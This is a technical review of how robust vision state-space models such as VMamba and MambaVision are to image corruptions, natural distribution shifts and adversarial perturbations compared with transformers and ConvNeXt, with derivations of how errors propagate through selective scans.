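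**Blur.** On frosted-glass blur, none of the newer designs improves much over ResNet-50, and VMamba scores 93.6, 86.0 and 87.3. Across the blur group, ConvNeXt-B and MambaVision-B are slightly ahead of VMamba-B, and Swin-B is well behind.

### ViT-B and its extra training data

ViT-B has by far the lowest mCE in Malik and colleagues' test, at 42.26. However, it was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of about 14 million images, and only then on the standard ImageNet training set that the other designs use. Malik and colleagues say this may explain its score, so the result isn't clear evidence that global attention is more robust than scanning.

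The published figures for three networks with ViT-B's architecture support that explanation. The version trained with the extra data has an mCE 21% lower than VMamba-B's. DeiT-B, which trained on ImageNet alone, makes 3% more errors than VMamba-B in Du and colleagues' test, and their weaker ViT-B makes 34% more. Since all three share an architecture, ViT-B's lead can't be used to measure the effect of attention.

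It is less clear whether ViT-T and ViT-S share this advantage. Malik and colleagues describe ViT-B as an exception, pretrained on a larger dataset than the other models. This implies that the smaller ViTs were not, but the clean accuracies of ViT-T and ViT-S make me doubt it.

ViT-S reaches 81.40% accuracy, while DeiT-S, the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone, reaches 79.8%. Alkin and colleagues list 81.4% for DeiT-III-S, so careful training without extra data can reach the same accuracy, but that model was trained for 820 epochs. If ViT-S did have the extra data, pretraining alone can't explain ViT-B's success, because ViT-S is 26 points behind VMamba-S.

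ViT-T's mCE of 153.7 is implausibly high for a small transformer. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021), which tested 20 networks on a subset of ImageNet-C, reports errors of 60.08 for DeiT-T and 65.54 for ResNet-50. If ResNet-50's error is scaled to 100, DeiT-T's is 92. Converting Du and colleagues' figure for DeiT-T to the same scale also gives about 92. ViT-T has the same architecture as DeiT-T and higher clean accuracy, so it should do no worse.

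The choice of images probably explains part of the discrepancy. In Malik and colleagues' patch-drop test, ViT-T gets 7.7% of the apparently undamaged images wrong and ResNet-50 only 3.3%, a ratio of 2.33. On the full validation set, their error rates are almost equal, at 24.7% and about 24%. ViT-T scores 223 on brightness changes, one of the mildest corruptions, which is close to the 233 that the ratio on undamaged images would give. If the corruption test used the same images, ResNet-50 made so few errors on mild corruptions that dividing by them made a weaker network look far worse than it was.

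This doesn't account for everything. ViT-T and ViT-S both score worst on contrast, fog, saturation and brightness, which all change the tones of the whole image. ViT-B also does worst on contrast, where it makes slightly more errors than ResNet-50. This pattern could come from preparing the images differently than in the ViTs' training, or from a real weakness.

Without those four types, ViT-S averages 65.5 and VMamba-T, the VMamba closest to it in size, averages 66.1. Leaving out a network's worst results makes it look better, so this isn't a fair overall score. But it does show that the two studies conflict less about global attention than their averages suggest, since Du and colleagues also found VMamba-T nearly equal to a transformer of that size.

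### Does the advantage shrink in larger networks?

Du and colleagues conclude that VMamba's robustness to common corruptions scales poorly with model size. Its error falls by 4.5 points from Tiny to Small, then rises by 0.2 from Small to Base. But their VMamba-B is also less accurate than VMamba-S on clean images, and its robustness gap is no wider. The second Base network, VMamba-B*, has a slightly lower error than VMamba-S. The two Base networks' errors differ by 0.7 points, more than three times the rise from Small to Base.

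Their argument also depends on changing the baseline between sizes. They compare VMamba-T with Swin-T, but compare the Base networks with DeiT-B, the best transformer of that size. VMamba leads Swin by 5.9 points at Tiny, 5.5 at Small and 4.5 at Base, or 5.2 with VMamba-B*. VMamba-T leads DeiT-S by 1.2 points, and the Base networks lead DeiT-B by 1.0 to 1.7. The lead over Swin may narrow a little with size, but the lead over DeiT is small even for VMamba-T.

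In Malik and colleagues' test, VMamba again does not improve from Small to Base, and its mCE rises from 53.08 to 53.76. Swin's rises more, from 63.04 to 64.98, so the problem is not specific to scanning. ConvNeXt improves by 2.6 points and MambaVision by 6.8 on the recomputed scores. Since MambaVision contains scans, a network that uses them can keep improving.

VMamba's rise from Small to Base comes entirely from noise. Its score on Gaussian noise goes from 38.3 to 52.6, while its average over the 15 corruption types other than noise falls from 57.9 to 56.2. VMamba-S is the unusual network, as it handles noise far better than VMamba-T, VMamba-B or any ConvNeXt. With only one trained network per size, chance differences in training could produce such a result. Swin-B falls behind Swin-S because it is worse on blur and digital corruption, although it is better on noise and weather.

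Training data may be a more general explanation for why larger networks stop improving. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* reports an error of 38.52 for Swin-B, seven points lower than for Swin-S, whereas Du and colleagues found a difference of only 0.8. This Swin-B has a clean accuracy of 84.9% instead of 83.5%, so it is a different trained network, probably one pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

Vim shows a similar pattern on clean images. *Autoregressive Pretraining with Mamba in Vision* (2024) reports accuracies of 80.6%, 81.2% and 81.0% for the Small, Base and Large versions with ordinary supervised training. When the networks were first trained to predict the next part of an image from the parts before it, accuracy was 83.2% for Base, 84.5% for Large and 85.0% for a still larger version. The scan did not prevent larger networks from improving once the training changed. Nobody has published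 the same comparison on ImageNet-C, so these results are only indirect evidence about corruption.

*State Space Models*, a paper at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, appears to be a revision of Du and colleagues' study, since its abstract repeats several of their sentences. The original abstract reports "scalability weaknesses" against natural adversarial examples (unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong) and common corruptions. The new abstract keeps the criticism for natural adversarial examples but lists corrupted images among the strengths of state-space models, which fits the ImageNet-C figures better.

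### Newer state-space models

Many recent papers leave out ImageNet-C, which limits what they add to these results. *CLIMP* (2026) trains Mamba networks on pairs of images and texts, and *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) compares Mamba with self-attention and a form of attention that needs less computation. Both test robustness on other image collections, such as sketches and artistic renditions, rather than on synthetically corrupted images.

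In *MuonSSM*, Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet-C. They kept MambaVision-T's attention layers but replaced its Mamba mixers with versions of two other recurrent models, LongHorn and Gated DeltaNet. Unlike Mamba, which only fades its old state, these two also remove part of what the state holds in the direction of the new input, which should reduce interference between old and new information.

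They then added their own modification, Muon, to each of the three. It limits the size of every new contribution to the state and keeps a fading sum of past contributions, so each input's effect is smoother and lasts longer. One might expect the limit to help when a corrupted patch produces an extreme value.

| Recurrence in MambaVision-T | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | mCE | mCE with Muon |
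|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 81.08 | 12.31 | 112.84 | 112.52 |
| LongHorn | 81.63 | 13.12 | 111.68 | 111.24 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 79.92 | 11.85 | 114.12 | 113.56 |

Muon lowers mCE by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, although Nguyen and colleagues call this a "significant reduction". The choice of recurrence changes mCE by up to 2.4 points, and the recurrences rank in the same order as they do on clean accuracy.

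The absolute figures are far worse than in other tests. The ordinary MambaVision-T classifies only 12.31% of corrupted images correctly. Malik and colleagues' individual scores for the same model correspond to an AlexNet-normalised mCE of about 56, half the value here. A different normalisation can't explain the gap, because accuracy isn't normalised and is also very low. The network also classifies 42% of artistic renditions correctly, so it hasn't failed in general. A fault in the corrupted images or in how they were prepared seems more likely, and the small differences between the recurrences are weak evidence of how they would behave in a standard test.

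## Does the result hold for detection, segmentation and natural shifts?

VMamba beats Swin on corrupted images in object detection and segmentation as well as classification, but it is also better at detection and segmentation on clean images. When the content of the picture changes, as in drawings or photographs with replaced backgrounds, VMamba usually beats Swin and is about level with ConvNeXt.

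Malik and colleagues discuss nearly all of these tests as forms of corruption. Only some of them damage an image in the way that a poor camera or heavy compression does:

| Test | Task | What changes | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-C | detection | ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital effects | corruption |
| Corrupted ADE20K | segmentation | the same effects | corruption |
| COCO-O | detection | real bad weather, paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos, handmade objects | mostly content |
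| COCO-DC | detection | generated backgrounds | content |
| ImageNet-A | classification | photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong | content |
| ImageNet-R | classification | artistic renditions | content |
| ImageNet-E and ImageNet-B | classification | edited backgrounds; ImageNet-E also changes object size and position | content |

### Corrupted scenes

A detector draws a box around each object and names it, while a segmentation network assigns a category to every pixel. Both can use an ImageNet-trained network as a backbone to extract image features. Malik and colleagues compared VMamba-T and VMamba-S with Swin-T, Swin-S and ConvNeXt-T as backbones for two standard networks, Mask R-CNN for detection and UperNet for segmentation. They corrupted the 2017 evaluation images of COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and 2,000 validation images from ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with a label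 for every pixel.

VMamba-T and VMamba-S beat the Swin networks on most corruption types in both tasks, and VMamba-T often beats even the larger Swin-S. Every detector does badly on frosted-glass blur and zoom blur. Malik and colleagues present these results in charts and don't calculate how much of its clean score each network retains.

VMamba-T already outperforms Swin-S on clean images. *VMamba* reports an average precision (AP) of 47.3 on clean COCO images for Mask R-CNN with VMamba-T, compared with 44.8 with Swin-S, 44.2 with ConvNeXt-T and 42.7 with Swin-T. AP runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, names them correctly and places the boxes accurately. With three times as much training, VMamba-T's lead over Swin-S shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.6. Malik and colleagues don't state which training schedule they used, so the lead on clean images could explain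 much or little of VMamba-T's success against Swin-S on COCO-C.

The segmentation result is harder to explain by better performance on clean images. On clean ADE20K images, VMamba-T has a mean intersection over union (a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions) of 47.9, and Swin-S has about 47.6. If Malik and colleagues' networks were this close before corruption, VMamba-T's lead on most corruption types would suggest some extra robustness over windowed attention. ConvNeXt would be a tougher comparison, but in their discussion of segmentation they compare VMamba only with Swin.

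Detection also lengthens the scan. Malik and colleagues used images of 800 × 1216 pixels, which give VMamba's first stage a grid of 200 × 304, or 60,800 positions, compared with 3,136 in their classification tests. VMamba keeps its lead over Swin, so a much longer sequence doesn't by itself make the scan fragile.

### Real weather, drawings and tattoos

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *COCO-O* that synthetic corruption can't reproduce changes in an object's pose or shape. They collected 6,782 images from the internet in six groups and labelled 26,624 objects in them. The weather group, with 961 images of rain, snow and fog, is closest to a natural version of ImageNet-C. The other five groups change the style or material of the objects.

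A standard detector loses 49.8% of its score on COCO-C and 55.7% on COCO-O, so the two tests are about equally hard. But COCO-O images are further from ordinary COCO photographs. They score 132 on a common measure of the statistical distance between image collections, compared with 41 for COCO-C.

In Malik and colleagues' test, VMamba-S averages 42.2 AP on COCO-O and VMamba-T 41.1, both ahead of the Swin and ConvNeXt networks. The VMamba networks lead on weather, cartoons, paintings and sketches, and also on the original COCO images. All five networks perform poorly on tattoos.

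These averages are surprisingly high. Mao and colleagues report only 21.1 on COCO-O for Swin-T in Faster R-CNN, a closely related detector that scores 42.5 on clean images. They also fitted a line through the results of 11 older detectors and found that COCO-O scores are typically about 0.45 times the clean score. By that ratio, a detector with VMamba-T's clean score of 47.3 should score about 21, and the best backbone in their comparison beats its prediction by only 5.1 points. Malik and colleagues probably scored the boxes differently, for example by accepting looser ones, so the order of their networks is more informative than the scores.

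VMamba-T leads Swin-T by 4.6 points on clean images, so the same line predicts a lead of about 2 points on COCO-O even if VMamba has no special robustness. By Mao and colleagues' measure, only a larger lead would suggest that scanning adds robustness.

### New backgrounds behind the same objects

VMamba's advantage disappears on COCO-DC, a set of 1,127 COCO images whose backgrounds an image generator has replaced with new colours or textures. The table below averages Malik and colleagues' full results across the colour and texture versions.

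| | AP, original images | AP, new backgrounds | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-S | 70.9 | 56.2 | 14.7 |
| Swin-S | 69.1 | 56.7 | 12.4 |
| VMamba-T | 69.3 | 54.7 | 14.6 |
| Swin-T | 66.3 | 54.4 | 12.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 66.2 | 54.3 | 12.0 |

(For VMamba-T, Malik and colleagues print an average of 54.57, but their colour and texture scores of 56.2 and 53.2 average 54.7.)

VMamba-S goes from 1.8 points ahead of Swin-S to 0.5 behind. VMamba-T's lead over Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T shrinks from about three points to less than half a point. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that VMamba's strong results on clean images don't carry over to these backgrounds.

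Small objects account for much of the damage. VMamba-S loses 22.7 points on them and Swin-S loses 15.3, which cuts VMamba-S's lead from 8.0 points to 0.6. This may be because the scan mixes more of the background into a small object's features, but the test doesn't examine that. VMamba-S still matches or slightly beats Swin-S on small, medium and large objects alike, so Swin-S's overall lead is best read as a tie.

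### Unusual photographs and artistic renditions

Both Du and colleagues and Malik and colleagues tested classification on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The table gives accuracy in percent for the Tiny, Small and Base networks. Du and colleagues tested two VMamba Base networks, and the table uses the first.

| T / S / B | ImageNet-A, Du and colleagues | ImageNet-A, Malik and colleagues | ImageNet-R, Du and colleagues | ImageNet-R, Malik and colleagues |
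|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba, original | 27.0 / 32.7 / 35.4 | 13.6 / 17.3 / 18.9 | 45.5 / 50.5 / 49.4 | 32.1 / 37.1 / 37.3 |
| VMamba, revised | – | 12.1 / 16.5 / 18.4 | – | 32.1 / 35.8 / 36.0 |
| MambaVision | – | 13.4 / 16.0 / 21.7 | – | 32.3 / 34.0 / 35.7 |
| ConvNeXt | – | 10.5 / 14.4 / 18.2 | – | 32.5 / 35.6 / 36.7 |
| Swin | 21.2 / 32.6 / 36.0 | 8.9 / 15.7 / 18.0 | 41.2 / 44.8 / 46.4 | 28.5 / 31.9 / 33.2 |
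| DeiT | 7.6 / 19.5 / 27.8 | – | 32.7 / 41.9 / 44.6 | – |

Du and colleagues report much higher accuracies for the same designs. Both image sets cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and a tester can let the network choose among all 1,000 or only those 200. Choosing among 200 is easier and would probably account for most of the difference if Du and colleagues tested that way.

In both studies, VMamba beats Swin at every size on ImageNet-R but has a clear lead on ImageNet-A only for the Tiny networks. The ImageNet-R lead is 3.0 to 5.7 points in Du and colleagues' test and 2.8 to 5.1 in Malik and colleagues'. On ImageNet-A, Du and colleagues' VMamba-B is 0.6 points behind Swin-B, while their second VMamba-B, at 36.8%, is 0.8 points ahead.

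DeiT's results show that these tests can be poor substitutes for corruption tests. On ImageNet-C, DeiT-B makes fewer errors than Swin-B and about as many as VMamba-B, but on ImageNet-A it is 8.2 points behind Swin-B and 7.6 behind VMamba-B. Global attention does well on noise and blur, but not on these photographs. Swin and VMamba share a four-stage layout that starts from small patches, which may help when the object is small or in an unusual setting.

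MambaVision has a severe weakness on noisy images, yet MambaVision-B has the highest ImageNet-A score in the table's Malik column.

The revised VMamba scores slightly higher than ConvNeXt on ImageNet-A and within a point of it, in either direction, on ImageNet-R. Malik and colleagues also tested the models on a set of sketches and on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. Averaged over all four collections, VMamba scores 37.3%, 40.6% and 41.5%, compared with 36.9%, 39.8% and 41.7% for ConvNeXt. They write that the Tiny and Small versions of both VMamba and MambaVision lose the least accuracy, but in their table VMamba-T loses 44.96 points and ConvNeXt-T loses 44.97, and MambaVision-S loses more than ConvNeXt-S.

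Malik and colleagues' appendix allows a direct comparison of VMamba's two versions, which differ in the size of the hidden state, among other things. The original is slightly less accurate on clean images, but it is better on ImageNet-A at every size, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and better on ImageNet-R by about 1.3 points at the Small and Base sizes. The revised version's smaller state may have reduced its robustness somewhat, but that version does better on the next test.

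### Edited backgrounds and shrunken objects

ImageNet-E changes ordinary photographs one property at a time. It can replace the background, shrink the object or move it. One setting optimises the background texture to mislead a classifier. The table again gives accuracy for the Tiny, Small and Base networks, with the revised VMamba.

| T / S / B | Unedited | Random background | Misleading texture | Smallest object | Random position |
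|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 96.1 / 96.1 / 96.4 | 88.1 / 89.0 / 90.0 | 76.9 / 78.5 / 80.4 | 83.1 / 85.3 / 86.7 | 80.2 / 82.2 / 83.8 |
| VMamba | 95.8 / 96.4 / 96.4 | 87.4 / 88.8 / 89.1 | 75.2 / 76.2 / 77.3 | 83.7 / 85.6 / 86.0 | 79.7 / 81.9 / 83.6 |
| MambaVision | 95.7 / 96.0 / 96.3 | 86.4 / 88.2 / 89.2 | 73.1 / 75.2 / 78.4 | 81.9 / 84.0 / 86.4 | 78.4 / 81.2 / 83.8 |
| Swin | 95.3 / 96.3 / 96.0 | 86.2 / 87.3 / 87.9 | 71.5 / 73.4 / 75.1 | 79.4 / 81.6 / 83.4 | 76.5 / 78.8 / 80.7 |

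The networks perform almost equally on the unedited images, so differences there explain little of the gaps on the edited ones. VMamba beats Swin on every edit. ConvNeXt beats VMamba on both kinds of background, and its lead on misleading textures grows from 1.7 points at the Tiny size to 3.1 at Base. ConvNeXt and VMamba are close on changes to object size and position.

The revised VMamba scores 2.8 to 4.8 points higher than the original on images with misleading textures, so the revision didn't make VMamba more fragile in general.

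ImageNet-B uses an image generator to place the original object on new backgrounds, guided by a caption, the object's category, a colour or a texture. MambaVision has the best scores on the colour backgrounds (89.1%, 91.4% and 91.4%), but ConvNeXt and VMamba are within two points of it at every size. The scores are all multiples of 0.1, so the test probably has about 1,000 images, too few for such small differences to mean much. VMamba beats Swin on the colour backgrounds by 1.6 to 4.8 points, although it lost its lead in detection under similar edits.

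Malik and colleagues also checked whether the networks' confidence matched their accuracy. The smaller ViTs are well calibrated on ordinary photographs but much less so on sketches, renditions and ImageNet-A. MambaVision, by contrast, is poorly calibrated on ordinary photographs and better calibrated on the shifted images. A network's accuracy under a shift therefore does not fully show how far a user can trust its confidence.

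### Networks trained with text

*CLIP-Mamba* (2024) gave early evidence from a different training method, CLIP, which teaches an image network and a text network to match pictures with their captions. The pair can then classify an image by comparing it with the names of the categories. The paper tests its Mamba image networks on 16 image sets that differ from ordinary photographs. The networks do especially well when the contrast changes or when a high-pass filter removes gradual changes in brightness, leaving mostly edges and fine detail.

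Those two tests do measure damage to the image. They build on *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), which published 17 such sets along with the answers of human observers. But the main comparison in *CLIP-Mamba* is between a Mamba network with 67 million parameters and a ViT with 307 million, and the paper doesn't name the training data, so its results can't separate the effect of the scan from the effects of size or training. The strength on contrast does match the ImageNet-C results, where VMamba and ConvNeXt both handle low contrast much better than the plain ViTs.

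*CLIMP* (2026) matched the image networks more carefully, starting from ImageNet-trained networks of about 86 million parameters and training them all on the same 12 million image–text pairs. VMamba with a Mamba-2 text network scored 46.6% on ImageNet-R and 15.6% on ImageNet-A, slightly below the 47.8% and 16.3% scored by a ViT with a newer form of position encoding.

*CLIMP* nevertheless reports the best average for VMamba, largely because of a 9.7-point lead on ImageNet-O. That set contains objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories and was designed to test whether a network can distinguish them from objects in those categories, so ordinary accuracy on it is hard to interpret. The two networks are tied at an average of about 31.5% on the other four sets.

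The text networks also differed. In a separate test of general classification, VMamba reached 29.6% with a Mamba-1 text network. With LLaMA, the text network paired with the ViT, VMamba reached only 26.1% and the ViT reached 27.3%. VMamba's advantage therefore depends partly on the text network.

Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, used VMamba to encode images for a language model. They compared it with other frozen image networks, using 196 image tokens and the same further training for each combined system. On tasks that require locating an object from a description, VMamba-T averaged 39.2%, compared with 21.0% for MambaVision-T and 17.8% for ViT-S. This suggests that VMamba preserves information about position well, which may help explain its advantage in detection. The study did not test corrupted images, and it uses "robustness" to mean the stability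 of the combined system.

That stability can depend on the shape of the image. A VMamba-T trained for detection fell to 14.9% on the location tasks with images of 1333 × 800 pixels, but reached 44.5% with square images of 512 × 512. VMamba-S still scored 47.9% at the larger size. A large detection-trained ViT had a similar collapse, which a bigger connection to the language model repaired. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla therefore attribute the failures to how image features reach the language model and how it uses them, rather than to scanning itself.

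## How does a corrupted patch affect the rest of the scan?

An error in one patch enters the hidden state and reaches every later patch in the scan, fading along the way. In Mamba, the error can also change Δ, B and C, which can make its effect much larger or much smaller.

### One error with fixed parameters

Suppose that a corruption changes the input at patch s from x to x + ε and leaves all other patches alone. If Δ, B and C are fixed, the scan is linear, and subtracting the clean output from the corrupted one leaves only the error. The error then passes through the scan like any other input. With δ for the difference between the two runs, the output k steps later changes by

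δyₛ₊ₖ = C Āᵏ B̄ ε

Outputs before patch s don't change.

For a state with a single number, the earlier values of A = −1 and Δ = 0.1 mean that each step retains e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, of the previous state. With B̄ and C set to 1 for simplicity, an error of 1 shrinks to 0.61 after five steps, 0.25 after 14 and 0.06 after 28.

VMamba adds the outputs of four paths. Any other patch comes after the corrupted one on exactly two of them, one along the rows and one along the columns. With the same retention on every path, an error of 1 spreads like this:

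| Patch | Steps by row | Steps by column | Error received |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corrupted patch | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Right or lower neighbour | 1 or 14 | 14 or 1 | 1.15 |
| Below and to the left | 13 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Below and to the right | 15 | 15 | 0.45 |
| Seven rows below | 98 | 7 | 0.50 |

The error spreads in a cross. A patch seven rows below receives slightly more of it than the neighbour below and to the right.

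### Noise on every patch

Gaussian noise puts a different error on each patch. If these errors are independent with variance σ², their variances add up along a single path:

σ² (1 + e^(−0.2) + e^(−0.4) + …) = σ² / (1 − e^(−0.2)) ≈ 5.5σ²

A constant signal adds up faster than the noise because its contributions all have the same sign. Its size grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − e^(−0.1)) ≈ 10.5, and its power by the square of that, about 110. The ratio of signal power to noise power therefore improves 20-fold, as much as it would in a plain average of 20 patches. With the exact B̄ of 0.095 instead of 1, the constant signal keeps its original size and the noise variance drops to 5% of its original value.

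The improvement from averaging approaches its 20-fold limit only in a long sequence. The first patch gets no averaging, and by the 14th the improvement is 12-fold. Adding a backward scan raises the limit to about 34-fold.

The scan averages out noise only if the image resembles the constant signal in the example. For a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 from patch to patch, neighbouring contributions nearly cancel, and the same scan reduces the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 20. A trained network has many channels with different rates of decay, and some can preserve such detail.

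Errors in different patches may not be independent. Fog and brightness changes shift many patches in the same direction, so the scan accumulates the error as it would a constant signal, and averaging doesn't cancel it.

At the Tiny and Base sizes, VMamba's lead over ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C comes mostly from fog and frost. If averaging explained VMamba's robustness, that lead should come mainly from noise. MambaVision also contains scans, and it does very badly on noise. The linear example helps explain what one scan can do, but it poorly predicts how whole networks rank.

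### When the error changes Δ, B and C

In a selective scan, the corrupted patch also produces the wrong step size and projections. Let a prime mark the values in the corrupted run. The error in the state just after patch s is then

δhₛ = B̄ₛ ε + (B̄ₛ′ − B̄ₛ)(xₛ + ε) + (Āₛ′ − Āₛ) hₛ₋₁

The first term also appears in the fixed case. The second arises because the network writes the patch into the state with the wrong strength or direction, and the third because it keeps too much or too little of the old state.

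The output at the corrupted patch gets one more term, because C is wrong there too:

δyₛ = Cₛ δhₛ + (Cₛ′ − Cₛ) hₛ′

Later patches compute their own Δ, B and C from clean content, so from there on the error only decays:

δyₛ₊ₖ = Cₛ₊ₖ Āₛ₊ₖ ⋯ Āₛ₊₁ δhₛ

This holds for one scan along one path. In VMamba, a small convolution before the scan spreads the error to the eight neighbouring patches, and in the next block nearly every patch contains some of it.

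The extra terms can be larger than the original one. Suppose the state is at 1, the patch's value rises from 1 to 2, and B stays at 1. The effect depends on what happens to the step size:

| Δ at the corrupted patch | Error in the state | Error 14 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (unchanged) | 0.095 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.213 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

If the network responds to the corruption with a large step, the error becomes nine times worse, while a small step nearly removes it. With the common approximation B̄ ≈ ΔB, the error for Δ = 2 would be about 3.1. The formula doesn't determine which step a trained network takes in response to noise or fog, so that has to be measured.

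B can also amplify a corruption. It is a linear function of the patch, so doubling all of a patch's features quadruples the patch's contribution to the state, even if Δ doesn't change. Normalisation before the mixer limits this growth. All channels share the same B and C, so an error in one feature can affect how every channel's state is written and read.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the extra terms are small in MambaVision. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that replacing Δ or B with its mean in either of two blocks changed clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points. But a parameter that hardly affects accuracy on clean images could still harm it on corrupted ones.

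### The same error in attention

Attention responds to a corrupted patch differently. Let w be the weight that patch t gives to the corrupted patch s before the corruption and w′ the weight afterwards, with v and v′ for the value of patch s, and let m be the weighted average of all the other patches. Because the softmax makes the weights sum to one, the output at any other patch t changes by

δyₜ = w′ (v′ − v) + (w′ − w)(v − m)

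This formula doesn't depend on distance. If all 196 patches have equal weight and the weights don't change, each output receives 1/196 of the error, and averaging divides the variance of independent noise by 196. The scan in the example divides it by only 20. A slower channel can do nearly as well as attention at the end of its path. With Δ = 0.001, it divides the variance by 195 at the last of 196 patches, but still doesn't reduce it at the first.

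The worst cases also differ. In attention, a corrupted key can receive nearly all the weight from every patch at once, which makes every output close to v′. A single attention layer can't do worse than this, because its output is always an average of the values. A scan with the approximate B̄ has no such limit, but it recovers as clean patches replace the old state. Neither formula implies that one mixer is more robust in general, which fits the near tie between VMamba and DeiT on ImageNet-C.

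### Do small errors accumulate along the path?

Du and colleagues argue that every step of the recurrence adds a small error to the state until the prediction drifts away from the original one. Their evidence is that VMamba loses more accuracy when deleted pixels are scattered over the whole image than when the same number are deleted as complete patches. The difference reaches 30 to 40 points.

In the numerical example, errors accumulate only briefly. The variance of independent noise reaches 94% of its limit within the first 14 patches, while the constant signal is still growing. Deleting pixels at random differs slightly because the error depends on the image. On average, it scales every patch down by the same proportion, and it also adds noise. A linear scan doesn't make the scaling any worse relative to the signal.

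The comparison with Swin is a bigger problem for the argument that errors accumulate during the scan. Swin has no scan, yet it does better than VMamba when whole patches are missing and worse when the deletions are scattered. Du and colleagues attribute the gap between these two conditions to accumulation, but the gap must be larger for Swin. They also explain VMamba's advantage on scattered deletions by its tendency to average over all patches, which is nearly the opposite of accumulating errors. Scattered deletions damage the fine texture of every patch, and this would hurt most networks whether or not they scan.

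In *TRUST*, a method for adapting VMamba to corrupted images during use, Dastani, Bahri and colleagues (2025) point out that an error early in the sequence passes through many more updates than a late one. The early error reaches more patches, but each update also shrinks it.

*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that this decay also holds when the parameters depend on the input. The derivative of output t with respect to input s is at most a constant times exp(−κ(t − s)), where κ depends on the largest retention factor in the sequence. If that factor is close to 1, the guaranteed decay is very slow. For example, a channel with A = −1 and Δ = 0.001 at every step keeps 82% of an error after 195 steps. The theorem also concerns very small errors, and its constant can be large.

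Their experiment shows how much the position of an error can matter. They trained small networks to classify CIFAR-10 images (32 × 32 pixels, ten categories) as sequences of 1,024 pixels. The scan ran in one direction only, and the networks classified the image from a class token at the very end. They then put Gaussian noise on the first or last 32 pixels, which is the top or bottom row of the image:

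| | Clean accuracy | Noise on first 32 pixels | Noise on last 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| H3 (an older SSM) | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| RWKV (another recurrent network) | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

Noise in the bottom row reduces Mamba's accuracy almost to chance, while noise in the top row hardly affects it. One would expect the opposite if early errors grew along the scan path. H3 also has a recency bias but loses far less accuracy, so decay alone doesn't explain Mamba's drop. The selective parameters may contribute, though the networks also differ in other ways. The transformer's accuracy also depends on where the noise is, but it falls more when the noise is in the top row.

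Vim, VMamba and MambaVision do not classify an image from the last position of a one-way scan, so they avoid the riskiest part of this setup.

### Errors chosen by an attacker

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the most formal treatment of error growth. It studies adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker computes to make the network fail. The attacker can exploit whichever direction the network amplifies most, whereas noise and fog are not designed to do so.

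Their theorem sets a lower and an upper bound on the expected squared output error, added up over all positions. If the perturbation has mean μ and its mean square is at most M, the bounds have the form

μ² c₁ S_min ≤ E‖y′ − y‖² ≤ c₂ M S_max

where S_min and S_max add up the squared readout of each input, multiplied by the smallest or largest retention factors. Qi and colleagues conclude that fixed-parameter SSMs can't avoid accumulating errors, because the lower bound rises with sequence length.

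Ordinary noise has a mean of zero, which makes the lower bound zero and therefore not very informative. Even for a perturbation with a nonzero mean, S_min levels off as the sequence gets longer, because the retention factors shrink its later terms. The final step of the proof also omits a square on these factors, so the printed lower bound is too high when the state is a single number.

The theorem is meant to also cover input-dependent SSMs, but the proof uses the same matrix for the clean and the perturbed input. It therefore leaves out how the perturbation changes Δ, B and C, and their dependence on the input is what distinguishes Mamba.

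Qi and colleagues argue that Mamba can suffer an "error explosion" when Δ approaches zero, but the danger in the formula for B̄ comes from a large step. As Δ approaches zero, the inverse of ΔA in the formula becomes infinite, but exp(ΔA) − I goes to zero at the same rate, so B̄ approaches ΔB and vanishes.

*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) proves that small changes to Mamba's state and input lead to deviations that do not grow exponentially over time, which in a vision model means along the scan path. A corrupted patch can still introduce a large error when it is scanned.

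Qi and colleagues' experiments are more informative than the theorem. They trained four-layer networks on CIFAR-10, again as sequences of 1,024 pixels. S4, DSS and S5 are SSMs with fixed parameters, and Mega combines a fixed SSM with attention. With ordinary training, a standard attack reduced all five final networks to below 1% accuracy. The table shows the results after two kinds of adversarial training, PGD-AT and TRADES, which include attacked images in the training data. AutoAttack combines four attacks.

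| Accuracy (%) | Clean, PGD-AT | AutoAttack, PGD-AT | Clean, TRADES | AutoAttack, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 64.7 | 30.9 | 63.9 | 30.6 |
| DSS | 64.9 | 31.7 | 65.1 | 32.6 |
| S5 | 53.9 | 28.9 | 57.7 | 26.6 |
| Mega | 72.5 | 25.8 | 71.0 | 37.5 |
| Mamba | 58.7 | 33.1 | 60.9 | 29.9 |

After adversarial training with TRADES, Mega has the best accuracy under attack. After PGD-AT, it has the lowest AutoAttack score of the five and Mamba has the highest, so the paper's statement that Mega is best after adversarial training doesn't hold for both methods. Input-dependent parameters don't consistently make the results worse.

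Qi and colleagues also compared the features of clean and attacked images before and after each component. The difference grew across the SSM in every network, and it grew more than 40-fold in the Mamba network trained with TRADES. Linear layers and attention reduced it. In the Mega network trained with PGD-AT, attention removed over 90% of the difference on training images but only about 60% on test images.

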